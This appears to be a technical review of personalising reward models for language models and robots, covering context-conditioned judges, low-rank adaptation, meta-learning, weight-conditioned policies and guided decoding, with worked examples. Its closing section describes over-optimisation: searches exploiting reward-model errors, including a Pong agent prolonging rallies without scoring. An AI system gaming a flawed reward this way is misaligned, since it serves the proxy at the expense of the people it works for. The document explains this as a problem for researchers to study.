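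A context can also contain too much. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models profiles of synthetic users, each with about 200 statements of values based on a real survey and four statements about style. The best accuracy was about 75% with a full profile, compared with 42% without one. Accuracy exceeded 99% when the input held only the relevant statements, but the team had kept only test items that GPT-4.1 answered correctly under that condition, so that figure partly reflects the selection. The drop to 75% still suggests that the models had trouble picking out the relevant statements. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models mostly chose the one that matched the style.

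### Reward models that read written criteria

A developer who knows what a good answer requires can write it down instead of leaving the reward model to infer it. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model with eight billion parameters to score and rank several answers to a prompt according to a written principle, such as a preference for concise language without jargon. The model writes out its reasoning before it scores the answers. Four large language models supplied the target rankings, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for matching them. Of 200 hand-written principles, 150 were used for training and 50 for a test set called RABench, whose rankings human annotators checked.

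RewardAnything reached 81.9% accuracy on RABench, compared with 71.3% for the model it started from and 82.5% for GPT-4.1, which had helped produce the labels. A version trained and tested without principles still reached 67.4%, so many test pairs have one answer that is better under most principles. This makes RABench a weaker test than RPR of whether a model applies the principle, since the version without principles would score 50% on RPR.

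*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) independently tested RewardAnything. It corrected the model's published RM-Bench score from 86.4% to 83.1%, because the original calculation had averaged over samples instead of domains. On JudgeBench, which mostly tests correctness, the model was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. It was right in both orders only 62.6% of the time.

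Their own model scores each answer separately, which removes the effect of order. It predicts whether the answer satisfies a given principle, and the reward is log P(yes) − log P(no). A 90% probability of "yes" gives a reward of 2.2. Scoring an answer takes one output token and less than a tenth of a second, while models that write out their reasoning take over ten seconds.

On PrincipleBench, a test set with human labels, this model scored 91.6% and RewardAnything 73.5%. The gap is partly due to the scoring rule, which requires models that compare answers side by side to be right in both orders. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model that received no principle scored 89.5%, so reading the principle added only two points. PrincipleBench tests qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as accuracy, clarity and lack of repetition, so a model can do well by preferring good answers in general. The RPR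 results are better evidence that models can follow a criterion that goes against their usual preference.

More recent systems often use a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes general principles as a prior over criteria and a rubric as the criteria conditioned on the prompt, much like p(z | x). Objective rules, such as a length limit, are easier to apply than qualitative ones. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the two answers tied on the objective rules in 41% to 42% of test pairs. In those pairs, the preferred answer had the higher average score on qualitative principles only 58% to 59% of the time.

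Checking each criterion separately can help locate such errors. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) prompts a judge to decide which of two answers better meets one criterion, ignoring everything else, or to declare a tie. This is close to a contextual feature query, except that a language model answers instead of a person.

### When the context is missing or wrong

The robot's sensors supply the context continuously, and the user only has to teach the robot what it means. For a language model, the context has to be put into words by the user, the developer, or another model that guesses it from the prompt or from a summary of the user's history. Written criteria are easy to inspect and change, but the writer has to foresee what will matter.

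When no context is stated, a language model relies on the preferences it learned in training. Pitis and colleagues labelled the RPR test pairs according to five invented user profiles. Without a profile in the input, their trained model's choices matched one user's labels on 78% of pairs and another's on only 31%, which is worse than guessing. With the correct profile, its accuracy for the second user was 81.5%.

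A wrong context can cancel most of the benefit of providing context. *ProgressCompass* (2026) examines models that estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. Adding the correct context for the current subtask reduced one model's average error from 17.95 to 4.18. When the model's own estimate from the previous subtask determined where the next subtask began, the error was 16.70. A second model kept most of its improvement under the same conditions, so the damage depends on how good the estimates are. *AdaPRA* (2026) describes a reward model that can revise the rubric it receives. Revising the rubric may fix a bad criterion, but it also gives the person who wrote it less control.

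In the kitchen, a faulty sensor that reports a cold stove when it is fully hot raises the calibrated value of the direct path from 0 to 1. The robot then drives close to the heat, and its scores give no sign of a problem. Calibrated features treat the heat as known, but one could combine them with the averaging used for prompts. If the stove is fully hot with probability p and otherwise cold, the direct path's expected calibrated value is 1 − p. The path's expected score then exceeds the detour's by 0.8 − p for the host and 0.4 − 3p for the guest. The robot should therefore take the detour for the guest once p exceeds about 13%, and for the host only once p exceeds 80%.

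## Can a small weight update fit new preferences without losing old ones?

If the reward is a neural network that receives the robot's raw state, it may still be able to learn a preference that no user weights can express, such as a dislike of noise. Further training can change what the network measures, but it can also change scores that were already right.

### Why a few comparisons can do damage

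Suppose the coffee robot has a third feature, how level the cup stays, and the host's weights are (2, 1, 3). Path A keeps the cup at 0.9 on this feature, and path B, which turns sharply, keeps it at 0.6. The model scores A 1.1 higher than B, but the guest picks B. An engineer trains the weights on this one comparison until the model predicts B with 95% probability, which requires B to score 3 higher than A.

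Each gradient step moves the weights along the difference in features between B and A, (−0.4, 0.6, −0.3), and training ends at about (−0.7, 5.0, 1.0). The robot now chooses the slower of two otherwise identical paths and gives spilling coffee a third of its former weight. The guest may want neither change. The weights (2, 7.8, 3) fit the same answer with the same loss and change only the importance of clearance, but gradient descent reaches the first solution because it is closer to the old weights.

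In a model with three weights, one comparison puts only one condition on them, so many settings can fit it. A small network may have 130,000 weights and receive 200 new comparisons, so a huge number of settings fit those comparisons. Few of these settings preserve the old scores, and the new data doesn't favour the ones that do.

Fine-tuning a reward model on new preferences can make it lose old ones, which *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) calls catastrophic reward forgetting. In the paper's example, a simulated robot arm has a reward model for closing a drawer. A simulated user who prefers the arm to work from the right side gives 200 comparisons favouring the right over the left. After ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network, the reward is high only in a narrow region of states and actions. A policy trained on this reward avoids the left side, but it may push the table from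 the right and leave the drawer open.

### A low-rank correction

FLoRA limits how the network can change. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique from language modelling that freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction made from two thin matrices:

W + BA

In the team's reward network, a typical weight matrix W is 256 by 256 and has 65,536 weights. With a rank of 16, A is 16 by 256 and B is 256 by 16, so together they have 8,192 weights, an eighth as many. A compresses the layer's input to 16 numbers, and B turns those into a correction to the output. B starts at zero, so the adapted model's scores match the old ones until training begins.

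Scores can change even when W is frozen, because the network uses the sum W + BA. Any input that A doesn't map to zero can get a different score. 200 comparisons are also still few for fitting 8,192 weights. Restricting the update to BA narrows the range of possible changes, but it may not exclude the harmful ones, so this has to be tested.

Marta's team compared FLoRA with three alternatives. The first fine-tunes the whole reward network. The second, SURF, is an earlier method that creates extra training data by cropping the clips and by labelling new pairs when the reward model is confident. The third, co-training, fine-tunes on the new comparisons together with the original ones, which a deployed robot may no longer have. The simulated users ranked clips by the sum of the original reward and a new "style" reward, with an error rate of about 10%.

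The table shows some of the results. Each cell gives the average return (total reward) on the original task, followed by the return on the new style. Higher is better for both.

| Task and new comparisons | FLoRA | SURF | Co-training | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer, 200 | 3,576 / −94 | 3,506 / −126 | 2,432 / −29 | 2,971 / −18 |
| Close drawer, 400 | 4,622 / −3.9 | 4,203 / −1.0 | 3,663 / −3.0 | 3,412 / −10.7 |
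| Press button, 200 | 1,044 / −13 | 738 / −21 | 1,035 / −4.9 | 210 / −22 |
| Press button, 400 | 1,825 / −4.4 | 1,941 / −13.4 | 1,638 / −11.9 | 1,290 / −7.4 |
| Two-legged walker, 50 | 482 / 633 | 577 / 775 | 561 / 826 | 328 / 722 |
| Two-legged walker, 100 | 686 / 917 | 632 / 856 | 622 / 916 | 333 / 864 |

Full fine-tuning had the lowest return on the original task in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and number of comparisons. FLoRA had the highest return on the original task, or tied for it, in nine, but it came first on the new style in only two. With 200 comparisons about the drawer, FLoRA preserved more of the original task than fine-tuning did but learned much less of the new preference. These results are averages over five runs, which often varied widely, so the smaller differences mean little.

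Some of FLoRA's advantage may come from changing the reward less. Marta and colleagues measured how far each adapted drawer reward had moved, using a distance that ignores changes that can't affect the best policy. The distance was 0.216 for FLoRA and 0.327 for full fine-tuning, but a smaller distance isn't necessarily better, since a model that learned nothing would score 0. In another test, giving the low-rank correction BA more weight improved the style but worsened performance on the original task. Full fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the old weights would offer a similar trade-off, but the team didn't test it. Combining FLoRA with SURF gave a higher return on the original task than either method alone in all twelve settings.

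The team also transferred policies from simulation to two real robots. A four-legged Spot robot had to follow a person while staying on one particular side. After 100 comparisons, the FLoRA version succeeded in 65% of 20 trials and had near-collisions in 10%, compared with 75% and 40% for SURF and 10% and 20% for full fine-tuning. The second robot, an arm, had to close a drawer slowly. It pushed the drawer 2.58 cm with FLoRA, 1.40 cm with SURF and 0.05 cm with fine-tuning, and it moved most slowly with FLoRA. No version closed the drawer completely, which the team attributes to a spring that the simulation modelled poorly. A program answered the comparisons for both robots, so these trials test forgetting on real hardware but not adaptation to real users.

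### Starting from weights that adapt quickly

Choosing better starting weights can also make a few comparisons sufficient. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) searches for weights from which a few gradient steps give a good model for a new task. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) applied MAML to reward models for robots.

Let ψ be the starting weights and D_i the comparisons for training task i. The inner loop adapts the model to each task:

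ψ_i = ψ − α ∇L(ψ, D_i)

where L is the Bradley–Terry loss and α is a step size. The outer loop then improves the shared starting point, with its own step size β:

ψ ← ψ − β ∇ Σ L(ψ_i, D_i)

The outer gradient is taken with respect to ψ, through the inner step, so ψ is optimized for the loss after adaptation. Starting weights with a higher initial loss can be better if one step brings them to a lower loss.

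For a new task, the robot asks questions in rounds. After each round, Hejna and Sadigh reset the network's weights to ψ and fit them to all the answers collected so far. Continuing from the latest weights instead gave worse results, though it still generally beat PEBBLE, an earlier algorithm that learns each reward from scratch.

On six simulated tasks, such as closing a window or opening a drawer, the method used 200 to 2,500 comparisons per task, a twentieth of the number PEBBLE originally used. Success rates were close to 100% on almost all tasks. These counts exclude pre-training, which used 1.5 million comparisons (10 tasks with 25 variations each, and 6,000 comparisons per variation) that a program labelled from known rewards. The person teaching a new task therefore has to make fewer comparisons, provided that such data already exist for similar tasks.

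One experienced user taught four simulated tasks with 36 to 100 answers each. On a real robot arm, policies trained in simulation with programmed answers stopped an average of 6.1 and 5.6 cm from two target points, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 cm for PEBBLE. The team's threshold for success was 2.5 cm. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning from scratch to work better for a task far from the training tasks.

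MAML makes learning fast, but its outer loss has no term for preserving an old reward. Here that does little harm because each task gets its own adapted copy, but the drawer user wants a single reward that covers both the new style and the old task. Marta and colleagues describe their full fine-tuning baseline as similar to this method, but that baseline started from weights trained on only one task, so its poor results don't show how well meta-learned weights would have done.

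### Meta-learning two numbers per user

Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), introduced by Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, applies MAML to language-model users instead of robot tasks. Only the user weights over shared reward functions are personal, and there are just two. During training, MRM uses a tenth of each user's comparisons for the inner step and the rest to measure the result. The outer loop improves both the shared functions and the starting weights w0. A new user's weights are then

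w_u = w0 − α ∇L(w0, D_u)

where D_u holds that user's comparisons. The team used a single step.

MRM also gives more weight in training to users it fits badly. The outer loop multiplies each user's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where the threshold τ is the median loss in the batch and γ is 0.5. If two users have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, τ is 0.7 and the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40. Training was less stable when it kept only the users with high losses, so the method uses a smooth curve.

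The table shows the percentage pairwise accuracy on new users. PRISM has 1,287 users with about six dialogues each, and half of each user's data was used for testing. The Reddit TLDR data come from only 40 raters, half of whom served as new users with 50 comparisons each. The 100 and 150 refer to the number of comparisons from each *training* rater.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR, 100 | Reddit TLDR, 150 |
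|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| MRM, same text features | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| MRM, newer text features | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

MRM's headline results use text features from a newer pretrained reward model than the other methods used. When all methods use the same features, MRM scores 0.7 points higher than the shared model on PRISM and 1.2 to 1.3 points higher on Reddit. Every method became more accurate with more answers from each new user, and MRM stayed ahead throughout. LoRe again did worse than the shared model on PRISM, so the ten-point gain its developers reported remains unconfirmed.

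It is unclear how much of MRM's gain comes from personalisation. The implementation uses the Adam optimiser, whose first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If Adam starts afresh for each user, each of the two weights moves up or down by 0.001 on PRISM, so only four different personal reward models are possible. Training can scale the shared functions so that such small steps matter, but neither the main comparison nor the tests that removed one component at a time include w0 without the personal step. Learning each user's weights without meta-learning lowered accuracy on PRISM from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the shared model's accuracy. A method that stays close to a good shared model would avoid that loss even if it personalised very little.

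The extra weight on badly fitted users raised accuracy for the worst tenth of new PRISM users only slightly, from 37.2% to 37.9%. These users may have scored low by chance rather than because their tastes are unusual. If every user had ten test comparisons and the model had a 65% chance of being right on each one, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%.

### Sharing half of the adapter

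Two weights can't change what a reward model measures, and a separate adapter for each user needs a lot of data. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise called P-ShareLoRA. All users share the matrix B, and each user i has their own matrix W_i, so the correction is B W_i. B fixes the directions in which the layer's output can change, and W_i determines when and how far it moves in each. P-TTT's update has the same form with a rank of one, since all its changes are along the same direction v.

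Liu and colleagues derive a bound on the number of comparisons needed per user. For a matrix with d1 rows and d2 columns, the bound grows with d1 × d2 under full fine-tuning and with k(d1/N + d2) under P-ShareLoRA, where k is the rank and N is the number of users. With 256 rows, 256 columns, a rank of 16 and five users, these quantities are 65,536 and about 4,900. They describe how the requirement scales, not how many comparisons are needed. If users differ in more than k directions, P-ShareLoRA leaves an error that more answers from the same users can't remove.

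The experiment used the five Reddit TL;DR raters with the most data, 5,373 comparisons each. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, P-ShareLoRA reached an average accuracy of 74.65%, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With the older GPT-J model, it reached 66.93%, compared with 66.13%. The versions of P-ShareLoRA that beat the baselines began by training one adapter on all the raters' data. Because all five raters took part in training, the experiment doesn't show how many comparisons a new rater would need to provide.

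### When is this still "without retraining"?

MRM avoids full retraining because it adjusts only two numbers. FLoRA also avoids it for the reward model, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and needs none of the old comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh's method is harder to classify because it updates every weight in the network, as full retraining does, but trains only briefly and only on answers from the new task. P-ShareLoRA would avoid full retraining if developers froze B and fitted only W_i for each new user, but the experiment trained both on 27,000 comparisons, which is retraining with fewer parameters.

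The difference in computation between fitting an adapter and processing a feedback history is greatest for large language models. Fitting an adapter requires backpropagation through the model, whereas processing a history takes only a forward pass. Once fitted, an adapter adds little computation to each score, but the model must process a long history again for each score unless the system can cache it.

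Storing a separate adapter for each user also takes a lot of space. A rank-16 adapter for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 131,072 weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 such matrices would need about 26 megabytes per user, or 26 terabytes for a million users. Sharing B halves the part stored for each user. MRM's two numbers per user would take up a few megabytes for all million users.

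Removing an adapter restores the original reward exactly. After full fine-tuning, developers can restore it only if they kept a copy of the old weights. Removing a single comparison from an adapter is harder, because its influence is spread over thousands of weights and developers have to fit the adapter again. If the reward model takes the feedback history as input instead, they can delete the comparison from that history.

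The more weights an update can change, the greater the risk of overfitting. Five answers from a new user are too few to fit thousands of personal weights, so it is better to fit a few coefficients or use a model that takes the answers as input. An adapter makes more sense when there are a few hundred comparisons and the existing features can't express the preference. Developers can check for forgetting by setting aside old comparisons unrelated to the new preference. If accuracy on those falls after the update, the update has damaged the old reward.

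## How does behaviour follow a changed reward?

If the coffee robot's policy was trained with the host's weights, the robot keeps taking path A even after the guest's weights replace the host's, because the policy doesn't use the reward model after training. In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) describe the same limitation in walking robots. An operator can send a new speed or direction at any time, but the balance between accuracy, stability and energy use is fixed during training.

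Behaviour can follow the new reward if the system searches for good behaviour when it is used, if the policy takes the reward weights as an input, or if developers train the policy further.

### Planning again

Many robots use a planner instead of a trained policy. The planner proposes paths, predicts the features of each and takes the one with the highest reward. This requires no policy training, but the planner needs a model of the robot and the room that predicts speed and clearance well. Once the coffee robot's planner has the guest's weights, it switches from path A to path B on the next trip.

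If the weights move in a straight line from the host's, (2, 1), to the guest's, (1, 3), A's lead over B is 0.2 − 1.6t, where t is the fraction of the way covered. B overtakes A early, at t = 1/8, when the weights are about (1.9, 1.25). A small error in the fitted weights can therefore send the robot down the wrong path, although near the switching point that path is only slightly worse for the person.

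Model predictive controllers plan only a few seconds ahead and replan many times a second, so new reward weights take effect almost at once. But planning gets harder as the number of possible actions grows. A walking robot has to coordinate a dozen or more joints, and a language model can write an enormous number of texts, so a search can cover only a tiny fraction of the options.

### Policies that take the weights as input

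A trained policy can respond to new weights if the weights varied during training. At the start of each practice run, the training program draws a weight vector w at random, and the policy receives it along with the sensor readings. The reward for the run is

reward = w · r + r_fixed

where r lists the rewards for the separate objectives and r_fixed covers requirements that stay the same for everyone, such as a regular gait. The policy learns a different behaviour for each w. At deployment, new weights take effect at the next action, with no search or further training.

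User weights fitted from comparisons can serve as w if the reward's features match the policy's objectives. The two walking-robot studies below use weights that add up to 1, so the host's (2, 1) would become (0.67, 0.33) and the guest's (1, 3) would become (0.25, 0.75). This rescaling doesn't change which path has the highest w · r, and it keeps large weights from making r_fixed negligible.

In *PCHC*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two such policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. One makes the robot stand up after a fall, and its weights balance saving energy against withstanding pushes. The other makes the robot walk, and its weights balance long strides against withstanding pushes. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated runs per setting. The baselines are policies trained with a single fixed reward.

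| Weight on withstanding pushes | Standing up: energy (J) | Standing up: survived strong pushes (%) | Walking: stride (m) | Walking: deviation from path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 463 | 62.2 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 481 | 68.0 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 518 | 75.7 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 583 | 92.0 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 666 | 96.6 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Baseline | 550 | 69.2 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

With equal weights, the policies beat the baselines on both objectives in both tasks. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 16 points to the survival rate, but raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds fewer than five. Policies trained at one fixed weighting did about as well at that weighting as the adjustable policies, so making the weights adjustable reduced performance little. In a demonstration, the robot also stayed upright when the team switched the weights from one extreme to the other mid-task.

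Li and colleagues argue that adding the weights to the sensor readings as inputs is often not enough. Their network also contains five sub-networks, called experts, spaced evenly between the two extremes. A Beta curve whose shape depends on w sets each expert's share of the output. For example, with offsets of 1 and a scale of 4, equal weights would give the middle expert 47% and its two neighbours 26% each. With the same settings, a weight of 1 on one objective would give the expert at that end 72%. A Beta curve describes a single trade-off, so the design mainly suits tasks with two objectives.

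Mousa's team gave the policy for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, three objective weights, one each for following commands, keeping the body steady and saving energy. They put rules about foot timing and posture into r_fixed. Under difficult conditions, the robot fell in 6% of runs with this policy, compared with up to 21.8% with designs that handled those rules differently. Across 100 weight vectors in simulation, the rank correlation between an objective's weight and the robot's performance on it averaged 0.84.

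The team reports that on the real robot, changing only the weights cut energy use by up to 30%, position error by up to 39% and peak tilt by up to 59%, compared with equal weights. The commands were not matched across settings in those tests. When the robot replayed the same recorded route five times at each setting, the reductions were 18%, 24% and 19%. Emphasising accuracy also raised energy use by 36% on the replayed route. In the fast tests, the setting for steadiness gave a smaller position error (0.92 m) than the setting for accuracy (1.19 m).

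A weighted sum also cannot favour some compromises. Suppose a robot's three possible gaits score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on two objectives. For any weights that sum to 1, the compromise scores 0.4 and one of the extreme gaits scores at least 0.5, so training never favours the compromise. The weights cannot express an objective that training left out either. For example, a policy trained on speed and clearance has no input for a weight on noise.

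Estimates of the extra resources needed for training differ. Mousa and colleagues report that their policy took about as long to train as one with fixed, balanced weights. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) used twice as many simulated robots and processors as for a fixed-reward policy. In their system, a second network adjusts the weights using the robot's own body sensors, without user input. The real robot carried loose boxes successfully in 85% of trials, compared with 67.5% with the fixed reward.

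### From a sentence to a weight vector

Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, let users state preferences in ordinary language, since few people can say what number they would put on clearance. A vision-language model describes what the robot's camera sees, including the room, the lighting, the objects and any people. A language model turns the user's remark into a rule tied to that context, such as keeping away from people in the kitchen, and adds it to a list that the user can read and edit. A second language model uses the scene description and the rules that apply to set four weights between 0 and 1 for a pretrained navigation policy, one each for a short route, distance from objects, distance from people and speed.

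On 27 scenes with hand-set target weights, the average error was 0.10 with the best language model and 0.44 with the worst. Twenty-four people rated the rules and explanations highly, but the robot never drove with the weights that came from their remarks. In separate tests, a Toyota robot made five runs per setting. A request for more distance from people raised the average distance from 1.01 to 1.25 m in an office, from 1.42 to 2.01 m in a kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 m in a supermarket.

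The robot's behaviour didn't always match what a user would mean by a request. In the kitchen, a request for efficiency shortened the route from 3.26 to 2.96 m, but the average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 m/s, so the trip took roughly 33 seconds instead of 14.

New weights also arrive late. Describing a scene took 9.6 seconds on average, and producing the weights took another 3.3. At 0.2 m/s the robot covers 2.6 m in that time, about the length of a test route. Until the new weights arrive, the policy still avoids collisions but may not give extra room to someone who steps into view. If the image model misses a person or detects one who isn't there, the weights will be wrong for the scene. Sethuraman and colleagues suggest replacing the policy with model predictive control, which could handle a wider range of objectives.

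### Keeping the best of N answers

A language model can follow an adapted reward without changes to its weights through best-of-N selection. The language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the adapted reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Each use requires generating and scoring N answers.

For the reader who likes 200-word answers, the reward is −|length − 200|. If the model writes four answers of 340, 390, 410 and 470 words, their rewards are −140, −190, −210 and −270, so the reader gets the 340-word answer, which is still far too long. Adding more candidates shortens the chosen answer only slowly. If the lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50, the shortest of 16 answers has about 312 words on average, and the shortest of 1,000 has about 238.

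Choosing the best of N candidates can make a particular answer at most N times as likely. If 5% of a model's answers suit the user, 16 candidates will include a suitable one 56% of the time. If only 0.1% do, the chance is 1.6%. The winning score may not show that every candidate was bad, because a reward learned from comparisons has no fixed zero point. Changing the prompt, for example by asking for about 200 words, often helps more because it shifts the whole range of answers before selection begins.

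### Steering an answer as the model writes it

Best-of-N spends most of its computation on answers that nobody reads. Reward-guided decoding applies the reward during writing instead. In a simple version, the system considers the likeliest next tokens and takes the one with the highest value of

log probability + c × reward of the text so far

where c sets the strength of the steering. Suppose an answer about the blue sky could continue with "Rayleigh" (probability 0.6) or "sunlight" (0.3), and the reward for the parent of a five-year-old is 1 point higher with "sunlight". With c = 1, the totals are −0.51 for "Rayleigh" and −0.20 for "sunlight", so the answer continues with "sunlight". Over hundreds of tokens, such choices can lead to an answer that best-of-N would almost never find.

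A reward model trained on complete answers may give meaningless scores to half a sentence. Scoring also takes a lot of compute. With ten options for every token, a 300-token answer needs 3,000 scores, compared with 16 for best-of-16.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, avoid a separate reward model altogether and use the language model's own probabilities. The user's preference is a piece of text, such as a dislike of games, so the method needs no comparisons and no training. Leaving out a discount factor, the score of an answer y to a question x with preference text p is

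score(y) = log π(y | x) + λ × [log π(y | x, p) − log π(y | x)]

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The first term measures how well the answer fits the question. The bracket measures how much likelier the answer becomes when the preference is in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues derive this by treating the model as if it already maximised a question reward plus a preference reward, and λ rescales the preference part. At λ = 1, the score is the ordinary log-probability with the preference in the prompt.

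Suppose someone who dislikes games asks for enjoyable ways to study mathematics. An answer about games has a log-probability of −40 without the preference and −44 with it. An answer about studying with friends has a log-probability of −50 without the preference and −48 with it. At λ = 1, the games answer scores higher, at −44 against −48. At λ = 20, the friends answer scores higher, at −10 against −120. The two scores are equal at λ ≈ 1.67.

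This score is a sum over tokens, so it also works for unfinished answers. Zhang and colleagues use it for best-of-N and for a tree search that generates several continuations at each step and extends the highest-scoring ones. They tested a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on PrefEval, which checks whether answers respect a user's stated preferences. A single answer scored 67.0, best-of-16 scored 74.1, and tree search with about the same computation scored 77.7. The results improved and then worsened as λ increased, and λ = 20 worked well on most tasks.

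In best-of-16 selection, REAR also beat an ordinary reward model with eight billion parameters on three of four tasks. That reward model hadn't been adapted to the user, so the result doesn't show whether REAR would beat an adapted one.

REAR depends on the language model responding to the preference text. When 100 turns of other conversation separated the preference from the question, a single answer scored 4.0 and tree search only 7.2. Good candidates were probably rare at that distance, and the preference text probably had little effect on the probabilities used to identify them.

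### Moving a robot policy in rounds

*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) exaggerates a similar difference in a robot's movements, but also trains the policy. The aim is to reach behaviour that the original policy almost never produces, so choosing among that policy's attempts would not help.

In each round, the robot attempts a task 30 to 50 times, and the user selects the attempts they like best, typically the top 40%. The team then fine-tunes the policy in two modes. With a special marker in its instruction, the policy learns to imitate the selected attempts. Without the marker, it learns to imitate all successful attempts so far. To produce a movement, the system computes the output of both modes and combines them:

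output = ordinary + w × (preferred − ordinary)

The experiments use w = 5, which takes the result well beyond the preferred mode. If the ordinary mode lifted a cube to 10 cm and the preferred mode to 11 cm, and heights combined in this simple way, the robot would lift it to 15 cm, and the next round would start from that height.

On a real arm that put a cube on a plate, three rounds with 150 attempts in total raised the maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. Three more rounds added only 0.6 cm. In a separate test, five rounds with 150 attempts cut the time for the task from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. The success rate stayed above 90% for most rounds. In simulation, stronger steering lowered the success rate by 20 to 30 points, and in one task it fell to about 30%. All the preferences were single measurable quantities, such as height or speed, so the tests don't show how well the method works for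 vaguer preferences.

In the theory behind PrefPI, guidance multiplies the probabilities of trajectories that the policy can already produce, so it cannot make an impossible trajectory possible. Repeated rounds can make rare trajectories common, but producing new ones depends on how well the network generalises. Variety in the original policy therefore matters. Rho and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations with heights from 12.5 to 17.5 cm and another on heights from 14 to 16 cm. After steering, the first policy reached about 24 cm with a success rate above 85%, and the second reached about 20 cm with a success rate of roughly 50%.

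Of these methods, PrefPI changes behaviour the most, but it also comes closest to retraining. Each round trains 467 million weights, 13.7% of the model, for 3,000 steps.

### A small set of policies for groups of users

For some robots, giving every user a different policy creates a legal problem. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of powered leg exoskeletons for medical use. The US Food and Drug Administration requires software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for these devices. A manufacturer might be able to meet these requirements for five policies, but could hardly do so for a separate policy for each patient.

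The PREC method therefore trains K policies, where the company that deploys the robot chooses K. It first trains a network to predict how the robot's state will change, using recorded movements from all users but no preferences. It then trains K reward models on top of this network, using movements labelled good or bad instead of comparisons. Training alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best fits their labels and refitting each reward model to its group of users. Each refit also gives a small weight to users outside that group, which keeps a small group's reward model from overfitting. Finally, PREC trains one policy for each reward model.

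Suppose a user has given five labels. One group's reward model assigns each label a probability of 0.8, and another group's assigns each 0.5. The probabilities of all five labels are then 0.33 and 0.03, so if both groups were equally likely at the start, the user belongs to the first with a probability of 91%. The same calculation could place a new user in a group, and the robot would then only have to load that group's policy. However, the robot can only switch among the K policies it already has. If it has one policy for people like the host and one for people like the guest, someone who hates noise would get whichever fits less badly.

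In tests on simulated walking and running robots with few and noisy labels, Kim and colleagues report that grouping similar users gave better results for users overall than either one shared policy or a separate policy per user. The advantage over separate policies is plausible because a handful of labels is too few to train a reward model for one person, and grouping pools the labels of similar people.

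The regulatory argument is strong against thousands of separately trained policies but weaker against a single policy that takes weights as input. A manufacturer could test such a policy at many settings, as Mousa's team did with 100 weight vectors, or offer only a few approved settings. Most of the falls in that test happened near the extreme weights, so a manufacturer could exclude those weights. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept tests at sampled settings.

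### When a search finds the reward's mistakes

A system that searches for the highest reward also finds options whose reward the model overestimates. As the system optimises further, its behaviour keeps scoring higher on the adapted reward but eventually becomes worse for the person. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

The coffee robot fine-tuned on a single answer from the guest shows how this happens. Its final weights for speed, clearance and keeping the cup level were about (−0.7, 5.0, 1.0). If the robot can choose only between A and B, it takes B, as the guest wants, and the error in the weights stays hidden. But a planner that can consider any path will favour slower ones, because the weight on speed is negative. With perfect clearance and a level cup, a path at full speed scores 5.3 and standing still scores 6.0, so the robot never delivers the coffee.

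Best-of-N has the same weakness. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores 99% of them correctly, but the other 1% have a true quality of −3 and receive the highest scores. The average true quality of the chosen answer is 0.87 with four candidates and 1.06 with 16, but −0.19 with 64, because there is then a 47% chance that the candidates include at least one of these misscored answers. If more comparisons reduced these errors to 0.1% of answers, 64 candidates would give an average quality of 2.0. A reward fitted to few comparisons can therefore support only a weak search, such as best-of-N with few candidates.

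The PrefPI experiments offer some indirect evidence. Rho and colleagues compared PrefPI with alternatives including FDPP, which fits a reward model to 50 labelled attempts per round and then trains the policy on it by reinforcement learning. FDPP beat PrefPI on one task that required new behaviour but made no meaningful progress on another. It also did much worse when the goal was simply to succeed more often. Rho and colleagues suggest that 50 labels may be too few for an accurate reward model and that its errors then carry over into the policy, but they didn't measure those errors.

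They also refitted the reward model in every round, because a model trained only on the original policy's attempts might score the new behaviour the search finds wrongly. This happened with Christiano and colleagues' Pong player, which learned to prolong rallies without scoring. New comparisons work best when they include the options the search currently ranks highest, because errors there do the most harm. For the coffee robot, one question comparing a fast and a slow version of the same path would probably correct the sign of the weight on speed.

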